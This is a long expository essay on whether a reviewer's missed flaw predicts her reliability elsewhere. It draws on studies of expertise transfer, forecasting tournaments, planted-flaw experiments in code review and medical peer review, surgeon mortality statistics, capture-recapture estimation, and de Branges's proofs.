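Even with good anchors, a person who always defers to expert consensus would score well on every subject without exercising any judgment, because the consensus is usually right. A more useful test would count only departures from consensus, adding points for those that prove right and subtracting points for those that prove wrong.

Any remaining correlation between accuracy on different subjects may just reflect intelligence or education. It may also come mainly from people with very poor judgment. A few delusional people who are wrong about many subjects can produce a correlation even if the best economists are no better than average at archaeology. Calibration complicates the question further because people can improve it with practice. Two forecasters who give an event a 90% and an 80% chance may hold the same opinion and differ only in how boldly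 they state it, but forecasts of 90% and 10% show a clear disagreement about the event itself.

People can also be right by luck. Aristotle suggested that there was land around the South Pole, but his reasons had little to do with evidence. By 1814 explorers had sailed far south without finding a continent there, and the navigator Matthew Flinders dismissed the idea. Flinders was wrong but had better reasons than Aristotle. One correct answer may therefore be weak evidence of good judgment, and if a school of thinkers took that answer from the same teacher, their agreement adds almost no further evidence.

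The little survey evidence available shows weak correlations. In a survey of the online forum Less Wrong, a rough measure of calibration correlated with IQ at 0.14, with belief in global warming at 0.13 and with support for immigration at 0.06. A correlation of 0.13 means that calibration accounts for less than 2% of the variation in belief in global warming. Support for immigration also depends on values, so it isn't clear that the question has a correct answer.

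### Why skill may not travel

Ballantyne (2019) argues in *Epistemic Trespassing* that experts are usually unreliable when they judge matters outside their own field. His leading example is the chemist Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and peace and later announced that huge doses of vitamin C could treat serious diseases and cure the common cold. When medical researchers tested this and found no such effects, Pauling accused them of fraud and careless science.

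Ballantyne says expertise requires enough of a field's evidence to answer its questions reliably and enough skill to interpret that evidence. An expert who moves to a new field lacks the evidence needed there, even if their critical thinking works equally well in every field, and there are good reasons to doubt that it does.

Ballantyne describes psychological experiments with mixed results. In a study from 1908, repeated in 1941, boys shot at a target under water. Those who had first learned how water bends light adjusted faster when the experimenters changed the depth, but the two tasks were very similar. In a later experiment, people who had solved a puzzle about medicine failed to solve one about warfare with the same underlying structure. Children in Brazil who did sums correctly while selling corn and peanuts in the street could not solve similar problems on paper at school.

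In another study, historians and high school students tried to reconstruct the Battle of Lexington from fragmentary, contradictory documents. Specialists in American history did best, but historians of other periods and places still did better than the students. The historians all asked who had written each document and why, while the students relied on their own experience. This result roughly fits partial transfer, in which part of the skill is general to historians and part is specific to the subject.

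Ballantyne concludes that experts usually can't know whether their skills have transferred until they have a track record in the new field. He says that if a classical pianist claims to play jazz like Oscar Peterson, we should ask to hear it.

He criticizes experts who expect their success to carry over to other subjects, but the same reasoning limits how much a failure in one subject should count in another. Pauling's belief in vitamin C could have come from not knowing enough medicine, which would be no reason to doubt his chemistry. His reaction to the contrary studies is more worrying, because a habit of explaining away unwelcome results could do damage in any field.

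*Gell-Mann checks* applies this to the newspaper reader from Crichton's story, and argues that one part of a mind represents the whole only if the mind treats every part the same way. A newspaper claims to cover nuclear power as rigorously as politics, so bad coverage of nuclear power counts against its politics pages. The post's other example is a philosophy teacher who misunderstood nuclear power. He never claimed to be a generalist, so the error is much weaker evidence about his philosophy. It is still some evidence, because he taught the subject to a class without noticing his confusion, and he might do the same with a passage of Hegel that he doesn't understand.

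### How much of a miss carries over

The size of this effect depends on the correlation between the two skills. Suppose that people's skills on subjects A and B are jointly normal, which means that each follows a bell curve and that average skill on B rises in a straight line with skill on A. Then:

shift on B = correlation × shift on A

Suppose a miss on subject A is evidence about a researcher's skill on subject B only because it is evidence about their skill on A. The drop in the estimate for B is then the drop for A multiplied by the correlation between the two skills. With a correlation of 0.3, a miss that lowers the estimate for A by 0.5 standard deviations, the usual measure of how much people differ, lowers the estimate for B by 0.15. A researcher who had seemed exactly average would now rank around the 31st percentile on A and the 44th on B.

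The formula pulls high scores toward the average just as much as low ones. We should expect a mathematician who is two standard deviations above average on A (about the 98th percentile) to be only 0.6 standard deviations above average on B (about the 73rd). Even that estimate is imprecise, because when the correlation is 0.3, knowing someone's skill on A exactly reduces the spread of possible skills on B by only 5%.

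The correlation can be read as the share of the differences between people that comes from something common to both subjects, such as patience or the habit of counting again, provided the common part matters equally in both and the rest is unrelated. This reading helps explain how Yudkowsky and Ballantyne can both be right about their own examples. Nearly all of the lost trust should carry over if the error clearly came from the common part, and none of it should if the error came from ignorance of subject A. Multiplying by 0.3 is for cases where nobody knows the source of the error.

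The same formula works for the pool of careful and careless reviewers. Suppose that 80% are careful on each of two subjects, but not always the same people. After a miss on one subject, the chance that she is careful on the other is:

| Correlation between subjects | After an ordinary miss | After an easy miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% |
| 0.3 | 76% | 62% |
| 0.7 | 71% | 39% |
| 1 | 67% | 21% |

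At a correlation of 0.3, missing an ordinary flaw in a proof hardly lowers trust in her opinion of a survey. Missing an easy-to-spot flaw still lowers that trust, but less than a third as much as it lowers trust in her opinion of another proof.

These are correlations between true skills, but studies can only measure scores, which are partly luck. If luck accounts for half of the variation in each score, a true correlation of 0.6 will show up as 0.3. Two short tests can therefore correlate weakly even when skill in one subject predicts skill in the other quite strongly.

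### Confidence across subjects

Researchers can compare confidence across different tasks because people can attach a percentage to any answer. For *Is There a G Factor for Metacognition?* (2020), Mazancieux, Fleming and colleagues gave 181 young adults in France four tasks of 40 questions each. They recalled pairs of words, answered general knowledge questions, judged which of two circles contained more dots, and added up the numbers in a string of letters and digits. After every answer, the participants rated their confidence from 0 to 100%.

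Mazancieux and colleagues found that people who were more confident than others on one task tended to be more confident on the rest. They also measured how well each person's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, adjusting for skill at the task. These scores were significantly correlated in five of the six pairs of tasks, including pairs in which accuracy was not. So the ability to tell when one is guessing seems to be partly general, even in people whose knowledge is uneven.

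Most earlier studies found no such link between tasks, but they had only 23 to 52 participants. With 30 people, a study would detect a true correlation of 0.3 only about one time in three.

Other work suggests that confidence is a stable trait. *Low Correlations between Intelligence and Big Five Personality Traits* describes a study by Kleitman and Stankov in which people's confidence ratings on five intelligence tests formed a single factor, separate from the factor for how many answers they got right. *Metacognition and self-concept*, summarizing earlier research, describes people's overall self-confidence as "reliable, but not very accurate". A reviewer may therefore sound sure about everything because they are generally confident, not because they are usually right.

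The gap between people's confidence and their accuracy changes with the subject. *Overconfidence in the Cognitive Reflection Test* reports an experiment in which 59 people took a general knowledge quiz and solved three reasoning problems that invite a quick wrong answer. They did about equally well on both. They underestimated their quiz scores, guessing an average of 5.9 out of 10 when the true average was 6.6, but overestimated their scores on the reasoning problems, guessing 2.4 out of 3 when the true average was 1.9. Muthukrishna, Henrich and colleagues (2018) studied four populations in *Overconfidence is universal?* and likewise found that overconfidence varied with the domain, people's knowledge of the task and incentives.

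These findings are compatible, because a person can be more confident than her colleagues on every subject while the whole group is underconfident on some subjects and overconfident on others. If a reviewer is right about 80% of the proofs she calls 95% certain, we can reasonably expect her to be more confident than her colleagues about surveys too. But subtracting 15 points from her stated confidence in a survey would be a mistake, because she could be much more overconfident about surveys than about proofs, or even underconfident.

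### How stable forecasters are

Forecasting tournaments provide the best long records of judgment, because every question eventually has an answer. From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, sponsored a geopolitical tournament that produced one of the largest collections of forecasts with written explanations. Its organisers named the most accurate participants "superforecasters".

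*Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared forecasters' accuracy in consecutive seasons, using 990 cases in which someone had answered at least five questions in both. Earlier accuracy predicted later accuracy better than any other indicator, with correlations of 0.72, 0.68 and 0.71. The next best predictor was how much people changed their forecasts at each update, with an average correlation of 0.57.

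Prior accuracy was much worse at predicting whether someone would do well on any single forecast, with a correlation of only 0.13. Luck plays a large part in any single outcome, and it averages out only over many forecasts. This noise makes it just as hard to infer a forecaster's skill from one bad forecast.

The 0.70 figure may partly reflect steady effort. Karvetski and colleagues multiplied each person's accuracy score by the share of the season's questions that person answered, and people who answer many questions one year probably do so the next. All of the questions also came from one tournament about world politics and economics, so 0.70 is an estimate of how well scores carry over to more of the same kind of work. The boys in the shooting experiment were also given more of the same kind of work.

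The same study suggests that some of what makes forecasters wrong is a general habit of thought that they carry from question to question. A language model scored more than 55,000 written explanations for 60 patterns of reasoning, none tied to a particular topic. Forecasters whose explanations showed oversimplification, confirmation bias or extreme confidence tended to be less accurate. A combined score correlated with forecasters' accuracy at 0.51, and at 0.46 when the researchers applied it unchanged to a separate forecasting study.

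In *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests*, Merkle, Petrov and colleagues (2024) examined whether skill at tasks other than forecasting predicts forecasting accuracy. They gave 170 people recruited on Facebook short tests of reasoning and numeracy, and asked them to forecast 15 quantities from economics, politics and entertainment. Test ability and forecasting accuracy had a correlation of 0.71. A set of tests that took 17 minutes predicted accuracy nearly as well, with a correlation of 0.61. In a second study, with 1,194 people and 36 questions, the correlation between test ability and accuracy was about 0.67.

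Performance on abstract puzzles can predict performance on real questions quite strongly, but the general factor behind this looks a lot like ordinary cognitive ability. Merkle and colleagues assumed that a single number could summarise each person's ability, an assumption they call "surely incorrect" but useful for prediction.

Being right on one subject probably predicts being right on another less well among professional researchers than among people recruited on Facebook, because researchers have already passed many tests of ability and so differ less in ability. If their test ability varied only a third as much, and the relationship otherwise stayed the same, a correlation of 0.67 would fall to 0.29.

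General measures also seem better at finding weak judges than at ranking strong ones. Merkle and colleagues learned more from their tests about people of low ability than about people of high ability. When Karvetski and colleagues sorted forecasters by the quality of their explanations, accuracy rose by 0.24 on a standardised scale within the bottom third, 0.12 within the middle third and 0.08 within the top third. These results fit the suspicion that a general factor of correctness mainly separates people who are often wrong from everyone else.

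None of these studies had people review proofs or safety arguments, and none measured the same people's catch rates on both. For two proofs of the same type, a correlation of around 0.7 between catch rates seems plausible. For a proof and a staff survey, 0.3 is a reasonable guess among people who are already good at their jobs, though it could easily be 0.1 or 0.5. Direct evidence is usually better. If 0.3 is right, one missed flaw in a survey is about as much evidence about a researcher's reviewing of surveys as three missed flaws in proofs.

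### From short-run accuracy to long-run risk

Transfer matters most when direct evidence is unavailable, as it is for predictions of human extinction. One purpose of the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was to find out whether people who are accurate in the short run hold different views about the long run. Its 169 participants included superforecasters and experts on subjects such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They answered 172 questions, ranging from events a couple of years away to catastrophes by 2100.

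In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* analysed the 38 questions that had answers by then. Superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of the educated public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

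Superforecasters and experts tied overall, but the results differed greatly between subjects. On average, superforecasters had given a 9.7% chance to the progress that AI systems made on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, while experts had given it 24.6%. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, to AI achieving a gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by 2025, which it did that July.

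Superforecasters came closer than experts on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

In both cases, superforecasters expected less change than experts did. The same tendency made them less accurate than the experts on AI, where change was fast, and more accurate on climate technology, where it was slow.

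Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this to the many questions about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts, but there was only weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule and none that it beat the trend rule.

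The institute found no statistically significant results on the question that motivated the tournament. The correlations between people's short-run accuracy and their estimates of various long-term risks were all close to zero. The institute concludes that short-run accuracy so far provides limited evidence about whose long-term risk estimates are most credible.

This result can't directly show whether accuracy transfers, because nobody yet knows who is right about 2100. It does show that the more accurate forecasters did not lean towards either high or low estimates of risk, so these data give no grounds for dismissing either the worried experts or the unworried superforecasters because of their short-run record.

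Several things could produce a zero correlation even if good judgment does carry over between subjects. The participants were all fairly similar in skill, and 38 questions leave a lot of noise in each person's score. With 169 people, a correlation has to exceed about 0.15 to be statistically significant, so the study could have missed a weak one. If the best estimate of a risk lies in the middle of the range, accurate forecasters would cluster around it, and their average would not differ from everyone else's. The short-run questions may also have been a poor test, because a forecaster could score well on many of them by assuming that things would go on as before, whereas someone who forecasts extinction expects that pattern to break at some point.

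An overall score also combines questions on subjects as different as AI benchmarks and the price of hydrogen. Suppose a forecaster thought AI posed little risk this century because she expected it to progress slowly. The Olympiad result undermines that estimate, however good her general record is, because the estimate depends on slow progress. If she based her low estimate on something else, such as confidence that people would keep control of AI systems, her surprise at the speed of progress counts against it only to the extent that being wrong on one subject predicts being wrong on another, and the effect should be much smaller.

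The next large group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. The institute plans to test whether people who forecast well over five to eight years differ from everyone else in their views on existential risk.

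## How often competent reviewers miss flaws

Anyone can measure a reviewer's catch rate in an afternoon by planting flaws in what she reads. Several teams have done this with programmers and with reviewers for medical journals. In most of these tests, the typical reviewer missed more than half of the planted flaws. By that standard, the hypothetical careful reviewers who catch 60% of ordinary flaws are very good.

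### Security flaws in code

In a code review experiment published in 2013, researchers hired 30 developers to look for security flaws in a small web application with seven known ones. None found all seven, and more experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate or effective.

Developers who reported more real flaws also tended to report more flaws that weren't there. Their catch rates therefore probably differed partly because some developers reported suspicions more readily than others. Ranking them by misses alone would have tended to favour those who raised the most false alarms.

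Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, asked 146 people, most of them working in software, to review about 140 lines of code for managing employees' holidays. Each participant saw one of two versions, chosen at random, and both failed to check what users typed in. One version put the unchecked text into a database query, a mistake that security textbooks use as a standard example. The other accepted a number without checking its range, so a user could gain by entering a negative one.

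Of the 80 people who reviewed the textbook flaw, 52 caught it (65%), but only 14 of the 66 who reviewed the unchecked number did (21%). The two flaws have the same cause and much the same remedy, and Braz and colleagues considered the second one simple to find and fix. You can't reliably tell how many people would have caught a flaw from how obvious it looks once someone has pointed it out. A manager who heard about the unchecked number afterwards might well think that any competent reviewer should have noticed it, even though most didn't.

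Braz and colleagues then told the participants that the code contained a security flaw, without saying what or where it was. Thirteen of the 28 people who had missed the textbook flaw now found it, but only seven of the 52 who had missed the unchecked number did. Some of the others mistook an ordinary bug, which the team had also planted, for the security flaw.

The warning helped partly because many participants had been reading for other things, such as good programming style. *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) tested this by randomly dividing 150 people into four groups, each with different instructions for reviewing a new piece of code that contained two security flaws. The code wrote users' private details to an error log and protected passwords with an outdated method.

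| Instructions | Reviewers | Caught the private details in the log | Caught the outdated password protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review the code | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| Look for security flaws | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| The same, with a general checklist | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| The same, with a checklist tailored to the code | 41 | 46% | 68% |

Asking reviewers to look for security flaws greatly increased how often they found them, but adding a checklist brought no significant further improvement, even though each checklist had items that pointed to both flaws. Years of professional experience did not significantly predict success in either experiment. In the 2021 experiment, people did better if they often reviewed code or said they thought about security when writing code.

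Reviewers' accounts of what they look for are unreliable. When Braz and Bacchelli (2022) asked roughly 180 developers which issues they focused on in code review, only nine mentioned security. When the researchers then brought up security, 111 said they always considered it. A reviewer's claim that she always checks for a certain kind of flaw is therefore weak evidence that she checked for it in a particular review.

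It makes sense to find out what a reviewer's manager asked her to look for before counting a missed flaw against her. Of the 33 people with no special instructions, 32 missed the private details in the log, which is much stronger evidence about the instructions than about any one of those people.

The totals from the 2022 experiment also give a rough idea of how well one miss predicts another. Of the 117 people told to look for security flaws, 54 caught the private details, 73 caught the outdated password protection, and 42 or 43 caught both. If catching one flaw were unrelated to catching the other, only about 34 people would have caught both. Slightly less than half of those who missed the private details caught the other flaw, compared with 62% of the whole group.

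That fall of 13 to 15 points is larger than the 5-point fall after an ordinary miss in the hypothetical pool. But the participants looked for both flaws in the same code in one sitting, so anyone tired or in a hurry would tend to miss both. The link between a reviewer's misses in different months is probably weaker. In the 2021 experiment, catching the ordinary bug did not significantly predict catching the security flaw, though the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a fairly strong link.

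### Flaws that reached the public

The unchecked number resembles Heartbleed, a real bug in OpenSSL, a free library that much of the web uses to encrypt traffic. The code accepted a length from another computer without checking it against the amount of data that had arrived. The programmer who wrote the code overlooked the missing check, and so did the colleague who reviewed it. The flaw went out in a 2012 release and became public in April 2014, after researchers at Google and at the security company Codenomicon had found it independently.

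If only about a fifth of reviewers would catch a flaw like this, the OpenSSL reviewer did no worse than most. The comparison slightly favors him, because someone who reviews encryption software should be looking for security flaws and be better at finding them than volunteers in an online experiment. His miss is therefore weak evidence against him.

Nobody knows how many people read the code containing Heartbleed during the two years it was open to anyone. People who used the library without opening the file can't be counted as having missed the flaw, because they never read the code. This weakens another common defence, that everyone else missed Heartbleed too.

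A similar problem arises with smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency. In March 2023 an attacker took about $197 million from Euler Finance, a lending service whose code several security firms had audited. The flaw came from a later change that most of those firms had not examined. Only the auditors who had reviewed that change missed the flaw, but someone reading a list of Euler's audits might have blamed every firm on it.

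Reviewers' records can also mislead because some reviewers take on riskier code than others. Researchers compared about 159,000 code reviews in Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, with 667 security flaws found after release. Files that more developers had reviewed were more likely to contain one of these flaws, even after allowing for file size. This is probably because difficult files attract more reviewers and also contain more flaws, not because extra reviewers made the code worse. If so, a developer who reviews the riskiest code will be linked to more missed flaws than an equally good colleague who reviews simple changes.

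In the same comparison, files had fewer flaws when their reviewers had previously helped review security fixes. Experience with the particular kind of flaw seems to help where general seniority does not. Such experience may be rare, since Braz and colleagues cite a finding that only about 1% of review comments in Chromium concerned possible security flaws.

### Planted errors in medical papers

Reviewing a medical paper is closer to reviewing a safety argument, because many of the flaws are in the reasoning or study design. Godlee and colleagues took a paper that a general medical journal had accepted, added eight weaknesses, and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers (*Effect on the quality of peer-review of blinding reviewers*, 1998). The 221 who replied commented on an average of two of them. A few spotted four or five, but many spotted none. Neither hiding the authors' names nor asking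 reviewers to sign their reports made a difference to the number spotted.

*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports a larger trial with 607 reviewers at the *BMJ*. The team planted nine major and five minor errors in each of three papers and sent the papers out over several months. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or about 30% of the major errors planted.

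These averages understate how well the reviewers did the job the journal needed them to do. In an earlier report on the same trial, *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004) point out that some reviewers may have stopped looking once they had found enough errors to justify rejecting a paper. All three papers deserved rejection. Among reviewers who completed at least two reviews, 70% recommended rejecting the first paper, though on average they had caught fewer than three of its nine major errors.

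A reviewer can therefore miss most of the flaws in a bad paper and still reach the right verdict. But if an otherwise sound argument has one serious flaw, a reviewer who misses it will approve the argument. The planted-error trials may overstate how often reviewers wrongly approve papers with many flaws, but the same reasoning doesn't apply to arguments with only one.

The *BMJ* trial also lets us estimate how much reviewers differ. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, an article on the failings of peer review, the number of major errors reviewers found in the first paper had a standard deviation of 1.9. If every reviewer had the same 29% chance of catching each error, luck alone would have produced a standard deviation of about 1.4. The extra variation implies that reviewers' catch rates had a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points.

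One miss should lower a *BMJ* reviewer's expected catch rate from 29% to about 25%, a drop equal to the variance of catch rates divided by the average miss rate. This assumes that all nine errors were equally hard to catch. If some were harder than others, reviewers differed somewhat more than estimated, and a miss should count for more. But some reviewers may have done badly because they were short of time that week, in which case their results would be a poor guide to how they would do on the next paper.

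Editors' ratings suggest that some differences between reviewers persist from one review to the next. In a study by Callaham and Waeckerle in the Peer Review Congress' *1997 Abstracts* (1997), 33 editors rated 2,220 reviews by 526 people on a scale from 1 to 5. Stable differences between reviewers explained 41% of the variation not explained by the manuscript or the editor. If that figure holds generally, lasting differences between reviewers would explain about 80% of the variation in an average of six ratings. Callaham and Waeckerle considered the ratings only modestly consistent, but said they had seemed useful for eliminating poor reviewers and recognising exemplary ones.

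Credentials are a poor substitute for editors' ratings of a reviewer's work. *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers* (Callaham and Tercier, 2007) compared the backgrounds of 306 reviewers with editors' ratings of 2,856 of their reviews. Neither academic rank nor formal training in statistics predicted review quality.

In another abstract in the Peer Review Congress collection, van Rooyen, Godlee and colleagues did find that reviewers trained in epidemiology or statistics scored slightly higher. They also found that scores fell substantially between the ages of 30 and 50, yet their conclusion lists older reviewers among those who write better reviews. The results and the conclusion can't both be right, but five specialists in peer review put their names to the abstract. It would be silly to trust their other work much less because of this, especially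 since anyone who reads the abstract can see the contradiction.

Training seems to help only a little. In the *BMJ* trial, reviewers found an average of 2.13 major errors in the second paper without training, 3.14 after a self-taught package and 2.96 after a one-day workshop. Six months after the training, there was no longer clear evidence of a benefit. Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, examined ten studies of training for peer reviewers and concluded that it may slightly improve how well they detect errors.

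### How many flaws a fair verdict needs

Suppose a company is happy to rely on a reviewer who catches 60% of flaws but not on one who catches 40%. It wants to test a reviewer on known flaws, with about a 5% chance of failing someone who really catches 60% and an 80% chance of failing someone who really catches 40%. The number of flaws it needs is approximately:

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 0.24 ÷ 0.2² ≈ 37

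The first two numbers are the bell-curve values for the 5% and 80% requirements. The 0.24 is the variance of a single catch or miss at either rate (0.6 × 0.4), and 0.2 is the difference between the two rates. The company could require the reviewer to catch at least 18 of the 37 flaws. About 6% of reviewers with a 60% catch rate would then fail, and about 18% of those with a 40% catch rate would pass.

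Large differences in catch rate are much easier to detect than small ones. Eight flaws are enough to distinguish a reviewer who catches 60% from one who catches 20%, if catching two or fewer counts as failing. But it would take more than 600 flaws to distinguish catch rates of 52% and 47%, the hypothetical reviewer's expected rates before and after an ordinary miss.

A reviewer's normal work rarely provides that much data. If she reads a dozen safety arguments a year and 30% of them contain a flaw, she will need about ten years to see 37 flawed arguments. Someone else would also have to find every flaw she missed. By then, her skills and the kinds of arguments she reviews would probably have changed.

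Hospitals have the same difficulty with surgeons. In June 2013 the National Health Service in England began publishing individual surgeons' death rates. Researchers led by Kate Walker then calculated in *The Lancet* how many operations it would take to identify the poor performers. According to the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine's *Public reporting of death rates is unlikely to identify poorly performing surgeons* (2013), surgeons typically performed about ten bowel cancer operations a year, and would have needed to perform ten times as many for even 60% of the poor performers to be identified. Three years of data were enough for about three-quarters of heart surgeons and hip-fracture surgeons, but only 17% of bowel cancer surgeons.

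Harrison, Drake and colleagues (2016), in *Individual surgeon mortality rates*, repeated the exercise with the published figures. About 3% of colon cancer patients died within 90 days of surgery, and the median surgeon had 55 such operations on record over three years. With that many operations, the usual statistical check would flag only about 20 out of 100 surgeons whose true death rate was 9%. To have a 90% chance of flagging such a surgeon, the check would need more than 200 operations. In thyroid and weight-loss surgery, where fewer than one patient in 1,000 died, even a whole career would probably be too short to reveal a death rate five times the average.

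A clean record is weak evidence for the same reason. Harrison and colleagues warn that a death rate within the expected range is not reliable evidence that a surgeon is performing acceptably. If nobody has found a flaw in a reviewer's approvals, she may be excellent, she may have faced few flaws, or nobody may have checked. Reviewers are in one respect harder to judge than surgeons, because hospitals record deaths whether or not anyone suspects a mistake, while a missed flaw goes unrecorded until someone finds it.

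Harrison and colleagues recommend measuring outcomes more common than death, and analysing rare events for a whole hospital rather than for one surgeon. Similarly, an organisation that depends on reviewers could plant flaws, have colleagues rate the quality of written reviews, and judge the whole review process by the rare serious flaws that get through. Planted flaws may be easier or harder to catch than natural ones, so they are better for comparing reviewers than for estimating how many real flaws they miss.

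### Estimating the flaws that nobody found

Even a careful examiner may not know how many flaws a program contains. Harihareswara, a software consultant, describes how the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, hired its first security engineer. Tim Starling, who did its security reviews, chose an obscure web application and found 12 flaws in it. He then asked each candidate to find as many as possible. Chris Steipp found 13 and got the job, although Starling later said he couldn't confirm the exact numbers.

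If those numbers are right, a candidate who found only the 12 flaws on Starling's list would have seemed to catch every flaw, but there were at least 13. Any flaws that both Starling and Steipp missed would make the candidate's true catch rate even lower.

Capture-recapture is a way to estimate the number of flaws without a complete list. Ecologists use it to count fish by marking and releasing one catch, then checking what share of a second catch is marked. In a review, the flaws one reviewer finds correspond to the marked fish, and the flaws a second reviewer finds correspond to the second catch.

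Suppose reviewer A finds 8 flaws and reviewer B, working separately, finds 6, of which A also found 4. A therefore caught 4 of B's 6 flaws, or 67%. If she caught the same share of all the flaws, her 8 finds imply a total of 12. B caught 4 of A's 8 flaws, so his estimated catch rate is 50%. The general formula is:

estimated total = A's finds × B's finds ÷ finds in common

Together they found 10 different flaws, so about 2 remain. With so few flaws, the estimate is very rough. If they had found 3 flaws in common instead of 4, the estimated total would be 16. With 5 in common, it would be slightly less than 10.

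A bigger problem is that some flaws are harder to catch than others. Suppose a document contains 10 easy flaws, of which each of two reviewers catches 80%, and 10 hard ones, of which each catches 10%. On average, each reviewer finds 9 flaws, and 6.5 of these are found by both. The formula gives a total of about 12 flaws, when there are 20. It also puts each reviewer's catch rate at 72%, when the true figure is 45%. Together they find 11 or 12 flaws, so they would conclude they had caught nearly all of them, when 8 or 9 remain undiscovered.

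Capture-recapture usually underestimates the number of flaws, because reviewers tend to find the same easy ones. But if A and B divide a document between them and each reads mainly one half, they will find few of the same flaws and the formula will overestimate the total. The formula also assumes that every reported flaw is real, so a false alarm that only one reviewer raises adds to the estimated total and lowers the other reviewer's estimated catch rate.

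### What a second reviewer adds

A reviewer who has missed a flaw can still be very useful alongside someone else. Suppose one reviewer is expected to catch 52% of flaws, and a second is expected to catch 47% after missing an ordinary flaw. The first reviewer alone would miss 48% of flaws. If their misses are independent, the two together would miss only about 25%.

If the second reviewer had no known misses, the expected share of flaws that both reviewers miss would fall to 23%. Her miss therefore raises that share by about 3 percentage points, while removing her from the review would raise it by about 22. Even if she had missed an easy flaw, which would lower her expected catch rate to 28%, adding her would reduce the share of missed flaws to 34%. She would also raise some false alarms. If each reviewer objects to 5% of sound arguments, at least one of them will object to nearly 10%, though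 colleagues can usually check specific objections fairly quickly.

This gain depends on the reviewers missing different flaws. If the second reviewer catches only flaws that the first also catches, the pair still misses 48%. Two reviewers can come close to this without talking to each other if they find the same flaws hard to catch. Suppose half of all flaws are easy and half are hard. The first reviewer catches 90% of the easy ones and 14% of the hard ones, and the second catches 84% and 10%. Their overall catch rates are still 52% and 47%, but about 40% of flaws are missed by both.

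The number of reviewers needed to catch a flaw can depend heavily on the flaw. At the catch rates Braz and colleagues measured in a 2021 experiment, three randomly chosen participants would together have at least a 90% chance of catching the textbook flaw, but it would take ten to have the same chance of catching the unchecked number.

Better instructions can help more than a second reviewer. In the 2022 experiment by Braz and colleagues, a single reviewer with no special instructions had a 21% chance of catching the outdated password protection. Two such reviewers would have a 38% chance, but one reviewer told to look for security flaws had a 61% chance. For the private details in the log, adding a second reviewer without instructions would raise the chance from 3% to 6%, while one reviewer with instructions had a 46% chance.

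Adding a reviewer with a different specialism should help more than adding another who looks for the same things. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* examined 22 randomised trials and identified only two that tested adding a statistical reviewer. Both found that it improved the final manuscript, though both took place at the same journal. For a safety argument that rests on a staff survey, a survey specialist who recently missed a flaw in a proof may be a better second reader than another mathematician with a spotless record.

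## What failed proofs showed about their authors' other work

Planted flaws test how a reviewer does in one sitting. Over a mathematician's career, other people eventually check much of the work, so anyone can compare a failed proof with the rest. The cases here are famous partly because something went wrong, so they can't show how often one failed proof predicts another, but they can show whether the damage was limited to results that used the flawed step or extended to everything by the same author.

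### A correct proof from an unreliable author

In 1964 Louis de Branges, a French-American mathematician at Purdue University, announced a solution to the invariant subspace problem, a question about transformations of infinite-dimensional spaces, but his proof was wrong. In an interview quoted in MacTutor's *Louis de Branges de Bourcia*, he said the episode "destroyed my career" and that his colleagues had never forgiven it. He had become a full professor in 1963 and held a Guggenheim Fellowship in 1967–68, so he mainly lost other mathematicians' confidence in his proofs.

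Twenty years later he proved the Bieberbach conjecture, which dated from 1916. The conjecture concerns functions of the form z + a₂z² + a₃z³ + … that map a disc of radius one into the plane without sending two points to the same place. Bieberbach guessed that the size of the coefficient aₙ is never more than n. Before 1984, mathematicians had proved this only up to the sixth coefficient.

De Branges's argument depended on an inequality about certain special functions. According to Purdue News' *Purdue Professor Solves 68-Year-Old Math Problem* (1984), his colleague Walter Gautschi used a computer to confirm enough cases of the inequality to settle the first 25 coefficients. Gautschi then asked Richard Askey, an expert on such functions, whether anyone knew more about it. Askey and George Gasper had proved it in 1976, for entirely different reasons.

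Experts still expected to find a subtle error. Purdue News attributed this to earlier false proofs of the conjecture, including one announced in a Soviet journal, and did not mention de Branges's own record, which a university press office had an obvious reason to omit. MacTutor, however, quotes the number theorist Atle Selberg joking that de Branges, after so many errors, had now committed "the mistake of being right". Both the earlier false proofs and de Branges's own errors were legitimate reasons for doubt, and these accounts don't show how much each contributed.

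A seminar in Leningrad confirmed de Branges's proof when he made an already planned visit to the Soviet Union. Its members included I. M. Milin, whose conjecture de Branges had proved as a step toward Bieberbach's. In *A Proof of the Bieberbach Conjecture*, de Branges (1985) thanked the seminar and described how E. G. Emel'ianov had prepared it for three weeks by presenting an earlier paper of his. The group then went through the proof in five sessions, each lasting late into the evening. Emel'ianov and Milin wrote reports confirming it, and FitzGerald and Pommerenke (1985) mention that members of the seminar circulated their own condensed version of the argument. By then, accepting the proof no longer depended on anyone's opinion of de Branges.

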